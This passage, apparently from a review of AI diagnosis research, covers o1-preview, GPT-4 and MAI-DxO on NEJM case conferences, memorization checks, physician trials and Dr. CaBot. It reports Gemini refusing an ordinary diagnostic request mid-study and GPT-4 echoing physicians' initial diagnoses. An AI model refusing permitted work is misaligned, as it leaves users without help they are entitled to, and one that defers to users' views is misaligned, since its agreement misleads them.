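In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Brodeur and colleagues ran it on all 143 diagnostic conferences from 2021 to September 2024, with instructions adapted from the GPT-4 study. Two physicians who had worked on that study graded the model's lists of possible diagnoses, and their grades matched on 84% of them.

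o1-preview's list included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. All but three lists included something that would have helped a doctor toward the answer. The model also proposed the next test to order. In 87.5% of the 136 cases where this applied, graders judged that the proposed test matched, or was close enough to, the one the patient's doctors had used.

On the 70 cases from the GPT-4 study, o1-preview's list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. These figures count Bond scores of 4 and 5. The 78.3% figure counts only exact matches, and by that rule GPT-4 had scored 64% on the same 70 cases. o1-preview had the better list in 17 cases, GPT-4 had the better list in 5, and they tied in 48.

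Chance alone would seldom produce a gap this large, but more of the cases could have been in o1-preview's training text than in GPT-4's. According to the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, o1-preview's main training text ran to October 2023. All 70 cases had been published by then, but most appeared after the bulk of GPT-4's text was collected. Some of the 16-point improvement could therefore come from memorization.

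The preprint includes three cases that GPT-4 had missed, and they give mixed evidence on whether o1-preview was recalling the answers. For the patient with the rare dermatomyositis, o1-preview ranked the exact subtype first, which could reflect either recall or good diagnosis. Another patient had a skin infection with *Erysipelothrix*, a bacterium that people catch from animals. For this patient, o1-preview ranked anthrax first, a rabbit-borne infection called tularemia second and the right answer third, which doesn't look like recall.

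Brodeur and colleagues used the internists from the Google study as their physician baseline. On 101 cases included in both studies, o1-preview had higher top-1 and top-10 accuracy than the internists. The internists had answered for a different experiment, so this comparison has the same weaker baseline.

### Had the models seen the answers?

Researchers usually test for memorization by comparing a model's performance on cases from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its main training text ends. A model can't have memorized a case that hadn't been published yet, so if it does much worse on newer cases, memory probably helped with the older ones. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of cases from before the cutoff and 73.5% of cases from after it, which was not a significant difference (P = 0.59).

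That is weak reassurance, because there were few new cases. The percentages imply 87 correct out of 109 older cases and 25 out of 34 newer ones, so true accuracy on the newer cases could be anywhere from 10 points higher to 23 points lower. If accuracy fell by 10 points on unseen cases, a comparison of this size would miss the drop about four times in five.

The other studies included similar comparisons. The case counts for GPT-4 were calculated from its percentages, and the AMIE row splits the cases into those from before 2022 and those from 2022 onward.

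| Model and measure | Older cases | Newer cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, choosing from six options | 52.7% of 30 | 75% of 8 |
| AMIE, correct diagnosis in the first ten | About 60% of 237 | 55.4% of 65 |
| o1-preview, correct diagnosis on the list | 79.8% of 109 | 73.5% of 34 |

GPT-4 did better on the newer cases, but there were only eight. Averaging the three differences, with more weight for the larger studies, gives a drop in accuracy of about 3 points on newer cases, plus or minus about 10. This estimate is rough because the models and tasks differ. A very large effect of memorization looks unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. The newer cases could also be harder or easier than the older ones.

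Google could check more directly whether AMIE had trained on the case reports, because it had the training text. McDuff's group searched that text for 512-character stretches that also appeared in the reports. The preprint of *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* reports at least one match for 51 of the 302 cases, and none for cases from 2022 or 2023.

The results table in *Nature* is confusing. It lists 56 cases with no overlap and 249 with partial overlap, but the percentages in the "no overlap" row give whole numbers of cases only if there were 65. That is the number of cases from 2022 and 2023, so the digits were probably reversed. The percentages in the other row fit 251 cases, which is 302 minus 51, so that row may show the cases without a match, despite its label. AMIE's top-10 accuracy in that row was 61.4%, slightly above its overall 59.1%. If this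 reading is right, AMIE did worse on the cases that had appeared in its training text than on the rest.

A search for identical text can still miss a lot, such as a blog post that paraphrases a case and gives the diagnosis. A model trained on that post could learn the answer.

Outside researchers can rarely see a model's training text, so they check it for test cases by asking the model to recite them. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models the title and first sentence of published case reports and asked for the second sentence. The models' sentences bore little resemblance to the originals, and the models could not name the journals or authors. *EarlyDx* (2026) cut hospital X-ray and scan reports in half and asked models to continue them. It used randomly chosen reports as a control because radiologists reuse many stock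 phrases. One model with public weights showed no sign of recall, and two commercial models showed a faint sign, with the longest match only twelve tokens (words or parts of words).

Language models can reproduce medical text word for word if they have been trained on enough of it. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) tested Meditron, a model with extra training on medical text. Given the start of a passage from clinical guidelines, Meditron reproduced a run of 30 tokens exactly in 10.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for Llama 2, the model it was built from. The difference was much smaller for research articles, which resemble the conference cases more than guidelines do.

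A model that can't recite a case may still have seen it, as *EarlyDx* also points out. A doctor who read a conference case years ago may remember that the man with the strange rash had tularemia without being able to quote any of it. A model needs only that kind of memory to score a point on a conference case.

Nananukul and Kejriwal come closer to measuring whether memory affects the score. They showed models only the answer choices of an exam question and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models did this for about one question in four, but they were still accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct. Reconstructing a question doesn't prove that a model remembered it, since the model could infer the question from four unusual diseases. Websites copy exam questions far more widely than a journal's conferences, so if memory explains little of the score on the exam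 questions, it probably explains little of it on the conferences.

The best evidence about the conferences themselves may be the internists' results on AMIE's 65 newer cases, for which the search of the training text found no match. AMIE's list included the correct diagnosis in 55.4% of these cases, compared with 34.6% for the internists' unaided lists. This 21-point lead is only slightly smaller than the 25-point lead over all 302 cases, so memorization can't account for most of it.

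To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 80% to 70%, researchers would need about 290 cases on each side of the cutoff. NEJM published only about 38 diagnostic conferences a year between 2021 and 2024, so collecting enough new cases would take more than seven years, and by then the model would be long out of use. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) avoids the wait by drawing on many journals. It started from 3,817 open-access case reports, all published in July 2024 or later.

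## Old test cases and old programs in new studies, 2024 to 2026

Testing a model on unpublished cases, even old ones, is another way to avoid memorization. The researchers who compared four diagnostic programs in 1994 never released their 105 cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) used six of them to test whether physicians reason better with GPT-4 than without it.

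Four physicians on the team each read at least 50 of the 105 cases to choose the six. They wanted a broad range of medical problems and avoided extremely rare diseases and cases with few plausible diagnoses. The team settled on six cases because nobody finished more than that in an hour in pilot tests. They also modernized the laboratory reports and replaced phrases that would give the answer away. For example, "livedo reticularis" became a "purple, red, lacy rash".

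GPT-4 is very unlikely to have memorized these vignettes, but later models could train on some of them. The trial's supplement includes a representative case, and each new study enters the vignettes into a company's chatbot.

### A score for the reasoning

For each vignette, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests. Graders who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4 marked each answer out of 19.

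| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 6 |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

A percentage on this scale means something different from top-1 accuracy. A physician who leaves the "findings against" boxes empty but gets everything else right scores 13 out of 19, or 68%. One who fills in every box well but picks the wrong final diagnosis scores 17, or 89%.

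An advantage of the rubric is that a lucky guess scores very few points. But it also gives points for completeness, and an LLM can fill in every box in seconds, while the physicians had an hour for the six cases and typically finished five.

### Physicians with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone

Fifty physicians took part, nearly all of them in internal medicine, and 24 were residents. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, while the other half had only the usual resources. Goh's team also ran GPT-4 alone three times on each case, with a prompt they had refined beforehand. Brodeur and colleagues later gave o1-preview the same six vignettes, which they call the "landmark diagnostic cases", and compared its score with the earlier scores.

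| Who answered | Answers graded | Median score | Middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 119 | 74% | 63% to 84% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 125 | 76% | 66% to 87% |
| GPT-4 alone | 18 | 92% | 82% to 97% |
| o1-preview alone | 6 | 97% | 95% to 100% |

The estimated benefit of access to GPT-4 was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. The physicians with GPT-4 were also slightly faster and slightly more likely to choose the right final diagnosis, though chance could explain both differences.

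GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians working without it (interval 2 to 30), a lead of about 3 of the rubric's 19 points. The final diagnosis is worth only 2 points, so at least about a third of the lead came from other parts of the answer. Much of the lead may reflect how fully GPT-4 set out the evidence.

### What six cases can show

o1-preview's lead over physicians without GPT-4 was larger, at 20.2 points, but its interval runs from −0.4 to 40.9 and so just includes zero. The larger lead is less certain partly because Brodeur's team ran o1-preview only once per case. According to *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the analysis treated each LLM as a single individual. It is a bit like comparing one candidate with a class of physicians after a single exam with six questions. More runs would make the estimate of o1-preview's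 score on these cases more precise, but they wouldn't add any new diseases.

The LLM scored higher than the physician baselines on these vignettes, but the evidence for a real difference is weaker than Brodeur and colleagues suggest when they write that it outperformed those baselines in all their experiments. They acknowledge that o1-preview showed no robust improvement over GPT-4 on the vignettes (a difference of 4.4 points, with an interval from −19.0 to 27.7). The scoring also left little room for improvement, since a score of 97% is about half a rubric point short of perfect.

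The six cases show that an LLM can score very well without having memorized the answers. They don't show how much memorization helped on the NEJM conferences, because the scoring was so different. Six cases are also too few to show how often a model fails. A program that diagnosed all six patients correctly could still have a true failure rate as high as 39% on similar cases, which would not include exceedingly rare diseases.

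The two groups of physicians gave 244 answers in total, enough for a useful comparison on these six vignettes. But if GPT-4 helps most with a kind of case that isn't among the six, the trial would not have shown it.

### Why did GPT-4 help the physicians so little?

Goh's team had transcripts for 22 of the 25 physicians who could use GPT-4, and all 22 had used it.

The 50 participants had no training in using GPT-4, and 29 of them used LLMs less than once a month. An LLM's answer depends on how the user words the request, and the researchers had refined their own prompt. Some physicians may have used GPT-4 like a search engine, asking what causes a lacy rash instead of pasting in the whole case and asking for a differential diagnosis. GPT-4 would then have had only the findings they mentioned. Participants who used LLMs at least monthly scored 5 points higher with access to GPT-4 than without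 it, and the others scored half a point lower, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that experience mattered.

Physicians may also have anchored on their first idea and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, as residents had done with QMR. Training in prompt writing would do little to prevent this. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

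In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians answered questions about treatment and testing in five cases that unfolded in stages. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. That gain lies within the interval from Goh's diagnostic trial, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

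### Changing the training or the interface

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 physicians the same six vignettes and scored their answers with the same rubric. A facilitator first showed the physicians how to paste in the whole case. The researchers had also instructed GPT-4 to analyze the case, then compare its diagnoses with the physician's, and then list where they agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. One group saw GPT-4's analysis before answering, while the other answered first and could then revise.

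In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Ihsan Qazi's team in Pakistan had 58 physicians work through up to six vignettes with or without an LLM. LUMS, Qazi's university, says the model was GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, and that all the physicians had taken 20 hours of training that included how to recognize the model's mistakes.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases. Those in the AI group answered alone, then saw suggestions that GPT-5 had produced in advance and could change their answers. They did not prompt the model themselves.

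The kidney trial's figures in the table are top-3 accuracy, and the others are rubric scores.

| Trial | Physicians without the LLM | Physicians with the LLM | LLM alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, no training | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Pakistan trial, trained physicians | 43% | 71% | About 83% |
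| Bentegeac and colleagues, fixed suggestions | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The newer trials all found clear benefits, but in every row the LLM alone scored higher than the physicians who used it. In Everett's trial, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of this kind and also found that clinicians with AI did not consistently beat AI alone.

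Everett's 75% is the score the physician-first group earned before seeing GPT-4's analysis, not the score of a separate control group. These physicians knew they would get a second chance, so they may not have tried as hard the first time. Something similar may have happened in the kidney trial, where the AI group's initial accuracy was 25%, compared with 37% for the group that never got suggestions. The AI group also had more residents, which could explain some of the difference. In Everett's trial this effect was probably small, because 75% is very close to what Goh's physicians scored without GPT-4.

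Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over Goh's trial to the design of their system. That is plausible, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. But 39% of Everett's participants used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% of Goh's, so familiarity may also have contributed.

Whether physicians saw GPT-4's analysis before or after answering made little difference to their total score, but those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Anchoring on GPT-4's analysis may explain part of this difference. GPT-4 does well on these six vignettes, so physicians who follow it will usually do well too, but following it would do harm on a case it gets wrong. Even on these vignettes, a second opinion from GPT-4 lowered physicians' scores for these decisions in 12 cases, while raising them in 52.

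Asking physicians to answer first created a different problem, because their answers influenced GPT-4's. The instructions told GPT-4 to analyze each case before considering the physician's answer, but its analysis was often not independent. Its list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when they were in the prompt, and in only 3% when they weren't. QMR's lists had also moved toward the physician's view, but GPT-4's did so even though it had the full case. Everett and colleagues link this to how LLMs tend to agree with their users.

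The Pakistan trial produced the largest gain, 27.5 points after adjustment. Both groups had received training, so the trial doesn't show what the training contributed. It may well matter, but testing that would require a group with GPT-4o and no training. The physicians in Pakistan also had more room to improve than Goh's did. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, a trial with 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, also found that access to GPT-4o significantly improved performance on vignettes.

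GPT-4o scored higher on average than physicians in Pakistan, but the physicians outscored it in 31% of cases. Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the model seems to have missed. A physician who could reliably tell when to overrule GPT-4o would therefore have outscored it.

The kidney trial gives the clearest evidence that poor prompting is not the whole problem. In 178 instances, a participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5 suggested the right one. Participants corrected their answer in 85 of these and left it wrong in the other 93, even though they could see the right diagnosis. They changed only one of 69 initially correct answers because of a wrong suggestion. That is reassuring compared with the 1999 trial of Iliad and QMR, in which participants lost more than one in seven correct diagnoses. But GPT-5 was presumably right in most of the 69 cases,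 so this result is little evidence of how well physicians resist bad advice.

### DXplain against ChatGPT and Gemini

*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* also used the 36 cases from that 1999 trial, to compare DXplain with ChatGPT (running GPT-4) and Google's Gemini 1.5. Mitchell Feldman's group at Massachusetts General Hospital, which develops DXplain, ran the study and had received the cases from their authors more than 20 years earlier. The researchers say they had never used the cases to build DXplain, and they found no sign that anyone had published them.

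The LLMs received each case as text and were told to act as the discussant at a hospital conference and list at least 25 diagnoses. Halfway through, Gemini replied that it was only a language model and could not answer, so the researchers reworded the request. DXplain still needed the findings in its own vocabulary. Three physicians from outside the DXplain team marked the findings in each case, and two team members translated each finding that at least two of the physicians had marked. None of the five knew the diagnosis.

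The table shows how many of the 36 correct diagnoses each program listed when DXplain received all the findings.

| | DXplain | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first 25, without laboratory results | 20 (56%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| In the first 25, with laboratory results | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| In the first 5, without laboratory results | 10 (28%) | 7 (19%) | 10 (28%) |
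| In the first 5, with laboratory results | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

DXplain listed the correct diagnosis most often, but none of its leads was statistically significant. With laboratory results, it ranked the correct diagnosis in its top five in only one more case than ChatGPT did. The hospital system Mass General Brigham announced the results under the headline *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*, which is more confident than they justify. DXplain's developers also ran the test, and its knowledge base happened to contain all 36 diseases. Still, a program first developed in the 1980s performed comparably to two leading LLMs of early 2024 on cases that were probably new to all three.

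The three physicians who prepared the cases were unanimous on 91% of the findings when asked to mark all of them, but on only 20% of the findings that any of them considered relevant. With laboratory results, DXplain did better when given all the findings (26 cases) than when given only the relevant ones (23). In 2008, Isabel had done better with only the key findings, but the person who chose them knew the diagnosis. DXplain's result makes it more likely that hindsight explained part of Isabel's high score, although the two programs also handle findings differently.

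Reusing the 1999 cases also allows a rough comparison with physicians. In that trial, residents and faculty working without a program included the correct diagnosis on 46% of their lists of up to six. Feldman's group cites a 2024 test by Geoffrey Rutledge in which GPT-4 included it among its first six diagnoses in 61% of the same cases. The group considers this consistent with its own 64% for ChatGPT, but that figure counts the first 25 diagnoses. For the first five, its result was only 36%. GPT-4 therefore looks clearly better than the 1999 physicians in Rutledge's test and worse in the Feldman group's. The request for a much longer list may have changed the order of the diagnoses, or the two versions of GPT-4 may have differed.

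DXplain missed nine diagnoses no matter how the researchers entered the cases, and the researchers could trace the causes of these misses. DXplain's profile of cryoglobulinemia, a disease in which abnormal proteins clump together in the cold, lacked one of the patient's laboratory findings. For a patient with a tear in the wall of the aorta, DXplain subtracted too much from the score for that diagnosis because the chest pain had lasted three weeks.

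The LLMs found six of those nine diagnoses, and DXplain found more than half of the ones that each LLM missed. At least one of the three programs therefore found the correct diagnosis in 33 of the 36 cases. But the total of 33 uses each program's best result across several versions of each case, and a physician would have had to read as many as 75 entries per case to benefit.

Feldman's group proposes combining the two kinds of program without simply adding their lists together. An LLM could reanalyze a case after DXplain suggests a disease that the LLM left out. The LLM's explanation of a diagnosis that DXplain missed could help developers find errors in DXplain's knowledge base. An LLM could also translate the findings in a patient's record into DXplain's vocabulary, which the group's preliminary work suggests it can do reliably. DXplain could then run in the background and alert a physician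 to a well-supported diagnosis that nobody had considered.

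## Testing the steps to a diagnosis, 2025 and 2026

Like nearly every program before them, DXplain, ChatGPT and Gemini worked from cases that had already been written up. A practicing doctor starts with much less information. When a patient complains of weak legs, the doctor has to decide whether to ask about her diet, look at her gums or send her for a brain scan. In Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, objects to tests that skip this stage: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

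These choices may be the hardest part of diagnosis, because a doctor needs some idea of the answer to know which question is worth asking. In a finished case, the patient's doctors have already made them, and the text reveals some of their thinking. If it reports a vitamin C level, for instance, one of them must have thought of scurvy. The reader also gets the test results without the drawbacks of testing. In a hospital, tests cost money and take time, and some can hurt the patient.

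### Turning a conference into an encounter

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe a test from Microsoft that puts these choices back. The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) uses 304 consecutive NEJM conference cases from 2017 to 2025 and turns each into an encounter:

1. The physician or model under test reads two or three sentences about the patient. One case opens with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, too little oxygen in his blood, cloudy patches on his lung images and an unusually high share of red cells in his blood.
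2. The player (human or model) can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. Test orders must be specific, so "complete blood count" gets a result and "blood work" does not.
3. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the whole case file and answers only the request in front of it. It does not interpret results or give hints.
4. A pricing system adds up the bill. Each round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and test prices come from a large US health system's 2023 price list.
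5. A third model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and grades it from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, which means that the core disease is right and treatment would be largely the same.

At first, the gatekeeper replied "not available" when the published case did not contain a requested result. The user of INTERNIST-I had given the same reply when the program asked about cholesterol in Case 30-1969. Nori's group found that the gatekeeper's reply leaked information, because the player could infer that the patient's real doctors had not pursued that line of investigation. The gatekeeper now makes up a plausible result and doesn't mark it as invented.

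One risk of that solution is that the gatekeeper is given the final diagnosis, so the results it invents could fit the disease more neatly than a real patient's would. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, both real and invented, and flagged eight as possible problems, but thought none of them gave away the diagnosis. Physicians also graded 112 of the answers that the judge had graded. They disagreed with the judge about whether the answer was correct in only five, and in four of those they thought the judge's grade was too strict.

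Scores on SDBench aren't comparable with scores on the printed cases, even when the conferences are the same. In the earlier tests, the text stopped before the decisive procedure, so the model had to work out what the procedure would show. In SDBench, a player who orders the right biopsy can read the result. This probably helps explain why OpenAI's o3, a newer reasoning model than o1-preview, gave the correct diagnosis as its single final answer in 79% of SDBench cases, while o1-preview ranked the correct diagnosis first in 52% of printed cases after reading the whole history.

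### One model in five roles

Microsoft also built a system to play the game, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). It has one language model act as a panel of five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases and updates it after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best separate those diseases.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for findings that contradict it.
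- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The panel debates, then asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis. Dr. Test-Chooser's job resembles INTERNIST-I's "discriminating" mode, but MAI-DxO's model relies on what it learned in training instead of a table of numbers.

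字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news article, retells a case in which the MAI-DxO panel did better than GPT-5 alone. The patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and teeth that loosened and fell out. GPT-5 focused on the nerves, ordered one test after another and attributed the symptoms to a combination of causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with the patient's stomach bypass operation and a diet with very little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test for suspected scurvy, which confirmed the diagnosis. In Eddy and Clanton's terms, GPT-5 had picked a poor pivot, since far more diseases cause weak legs than cause bleeding gums and tooth loss.

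The 2025 results show what the panel added to o3:

| Player | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians, no references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cost limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no cost limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians worked through only the 56 newest cases, while the models worked through all 304. This difference doesn't seem to have favored the models, since they tended to do better on the 56 than on the full set. Most of those 56 cases were published after the models' training data ended, so memorization probably doesn't explain the models' lead over the physicians.

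Microsoft AI announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that MAI-DxO was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. Almost all of that lead came from o3, which even without MAI-DxO's panel was nearly four times as accurate as the physicians. A single panel with no cost limit raised o3's accuracy by only 3 percentage points, which could be chance, though it cut costs by 40%. Accuracy rose more for weaker models, and the average gain across the models Nori's group tested was 11 points.

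It's also unclear whether the debate between the five roles produces the benefit. The plain models were briefly instructed to order tests and ask questions, with nothing about costs or rival diagnoses. A single model with fuller instructions might do nearly as well, but the published comparison doesn't test that. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, make this objection to multi-agent systems in general, because such systems also generate more text and use different prompts than single models. They cite a large comparison of clinical agents that found only moderate gains in accuracy over single models, with more than ten times the text.

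### Physicians with and without their references

The 21 physicians came from the United States and Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. They could take as long as they liked and order any number of tests. On average they spent just under 12 minutes on a case, asked between six and seven questions and ordered seven tests. The best of them got 41% right. But Nori's group had told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online medical source.

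Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study had barred the physicians from consulting their textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues. Nori's group imposed the ban because the conferences and their answers are online and a search could have found them. Still, the ban made the comparison lopsided, because a family doctor who suspects a rare disease normally looks it up, while a language model has in effect already learned the textbook's contents in training.

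Microsoft answered the objection about references in the version of the study that *Science* published on October 22, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians identified 22% of the conference diagnoses without references and 36% with textbooks and online references, while MAI-DxO identified 83%. The critics were right that references matter, but references closed only 14 points of the 61-point gap between the physicians and MAI-DxO. If some physicians used their online access to find the published cases, even 36% is too high an estimate of their diagnostic ability.

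The remaining complaint, made in Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), is that the physicians were not specialists working together on difficult cases. In the 2025 study, 17 of the 21 were primary care physicians, whose job would be to form a first impression of such patients and refer them to someone else. Nori and colleagues concede this and ask whether a model with knowledge of every specialty should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. SDBench has no results for a team or for the invited discussants.

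The *Science* study also tested MAI-DxO and physicians on more ordinary cases from a large database of emergency department admissions. MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The gap was smaller than on the conference cases, mostly because physicians did better, as they had on the everyday vignettes used to test symptom checkers.

### What the tests cost

Reuters reports that diagnosis cost less when MAI-DxO chose the tests than when physicians did, but in the 2025 study, o3 without the panel spent about 2.6 times as much per case as the physicians. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that LLMs recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. The two studies suggest that LLMs order too much unless their instructions restrain them.

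In one case, a question took the place of a brain scan. A patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated while there. o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered early on that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital, and asked about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test was consistent with this, and the total cost was $795.

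Such savings are easier to achieve with the gatekeeper than on a ward because it answers any specific question accurately, while a real patient might deny drinking the sanitizer. The dollar figures are also rough because they leave out the waiting time, discomfort and danger of a procedure, so a risky biopsy may be priced lower than a safe but expensive scan.

Every patient in SDBench has a real and usually serious disease, so it can't show how often a model would send a healthy person for tests. Nori and colleagues say this kept them from measuring false alarms. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) also criticizes the open-ended format, arguing that free-form requests are harder for clinicians to audit than choices from a fixed set of evidence.

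*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (November 2026) presents EDBench-CP, which is meant to avoid some of these problems. It applies the step-by-step format to real emergency visits for chest pain. A model can request only the evidence that the patient's own doctors had obtained, so the design needs no invented results. But the model also can't follow up an idea those doctors never had. Besides accuracy and cost, EDBench-CP reports how often a model misses a dangerous disease. A plain accuracy score counts such a miss the same as any other mistake.

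### Ten tasks from the conferences

CPC-Bench, the collection that Buckley's group built from the journal's 7,102 conferences, tests more of the skills a discussant uses but gives a model less freedom, because the model reads what it receives and can't order anything. CPC-Bench has 47,648 questions in ten tasks. In some tasks, the model gives a differential diagnosis from the full written history, the pictures and tables alone, or a history without its normal findings. In others, it chooses the next test, gives the evidence for and against each disease, or finds the article that supports a medical claim. The rest include multiple-choice questions about cases and images.

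The number of conferences overstates the size of the test. The questions come only from cases published since 1980, and the tasks that require a differential diagnosis use at most 377 of those cases. The LLM judge agrees with physicians only 86% of the time, so a difference of a point or two between models on those tasks means little.

In one task, the model receives each history one event at a time, such as "at home during the three months before admission" or a visit to a clinic, and lists ten possible diagnoses after each event. Cases average about eight events, but the task uses at most five rounds. After the first event, the correct diagnosis was on o3's list in 27% of cases and on GPT-4o's in 24%. By the fifth, o3's rate had risen by 28 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 15.

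The two models therefore scored almost the same at first, and o3 moved ahead as more evidence came in. So a score from a finished case overstates how much a model could help a doctor at the first visit. Three months of vague symptoms may not contain enough information for anyone to make the diagnosis, and Buckley and colleagues have no physicians' answers for the same events, so the early results don't show that the models reasoned badly.

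In the task without normal findings, the researchers removed facts that a doctor would have had to look for, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes. Top-1 accuracy fell by only 2 or 3 points, which is slightly surprising. In Warner's program, absent findings had reversed the diagnosis of one heart patient. The small drop could mean either that normal findings seldom decide a conference case or that the models don't make full use of them, and this result doesn't show which.

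Models did worse when they had to interpret images. o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 76% on the text tasks and 67% on the tasks with images. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored 71% on the text tasks. Some of the difference between text and images may come from the tasks themselves, because a physician would also find it hard to make a differential diagnosis from pictures and tables alone. But the results also varied by specialty. CaBot, the group's own system, which uses o3, answered 79% of skin questions and 76% of questions about tissue under the microscope, but only 58% of heart questions. The models were also weak on radiology.

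Newer models have since replaced all of these 2025 models. Buckley's group runs a public leaderboard where developers can submit models to a private version of the test, so the scores should go out of date more slowly than those in a printed study.

### Dr. CaBot

In October 2025, NEJM printed an AI system's differential diagnosis beside a human expert's for the first time in the history of the conferences. The system was Dr. CaBot, whose name recalls Richard Cabot. When it receives a new case, it finds two similar ones among more than 6,000 old conferences and imitates the discussants' writing style. It then searches about 1.6 million article abstracts, up to 25 times per case, and writes a discussion with citations. It can also produce slides and a spoken presentation that includes "uh" and "um".

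The search clearly improves the citations. Given a medical claim from a conference, CaBot listed the article the discussant had cited among its first ten suggestions 54% of the time, compared with 27% for o3 without the search. This probably explains much of CaBot's overall lead on the text tasks, where it scored 81%. On images, where searching abstracts helps little, it scored 68%, about the same as o3.

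Five internal medicine physicians, three of them residents, then compared CaBot's discussions with those NEJM had printed. They read the two discussions of each case in random order and had to identify which was the AI's. Buckley and colleagues excluded cases in which the discussant had known the answer or used information that CaBot did not have.

The physicians named the source correctly in 16 of 62 trials, or 26%. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so they seem to have been misled. The evidence is slightly weaker than 62 trials would suggest, because a physician who attributed one discussion to the AI also attributed the other to a human. The physicians therefore made 31 decisions, 8 of them right. Guessing would produce a result this far from half only 1% to 2% of the time, depending on how one counts a case that a physician marked "unsure".

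One physician commented that CaBot's text had "human speech patterns" and the real expert's had "AI speech patterns". The developers had told CaBot to avoid bullet points and concluding summaries, which people may associate with chatbots. The physicians could evidently tell the two kinds of text apart to some extent, but mislabeled them.

They also rated CaBot's discussions higher on overall quality, justification, citations and how well they engaged a learner. The comparison covered 22 pairs of discussions, and the raters were generalists judging cases from many specialties. A discussion can also be rated highly when its diagnosis is wrong. Bokov's group cites a 2023 study in which LLM-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although some contained errors. A wrong diagnosis written in the style of an NEJM discussant could be unusually persuasive.

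### Patients whom nobody had diagnosed

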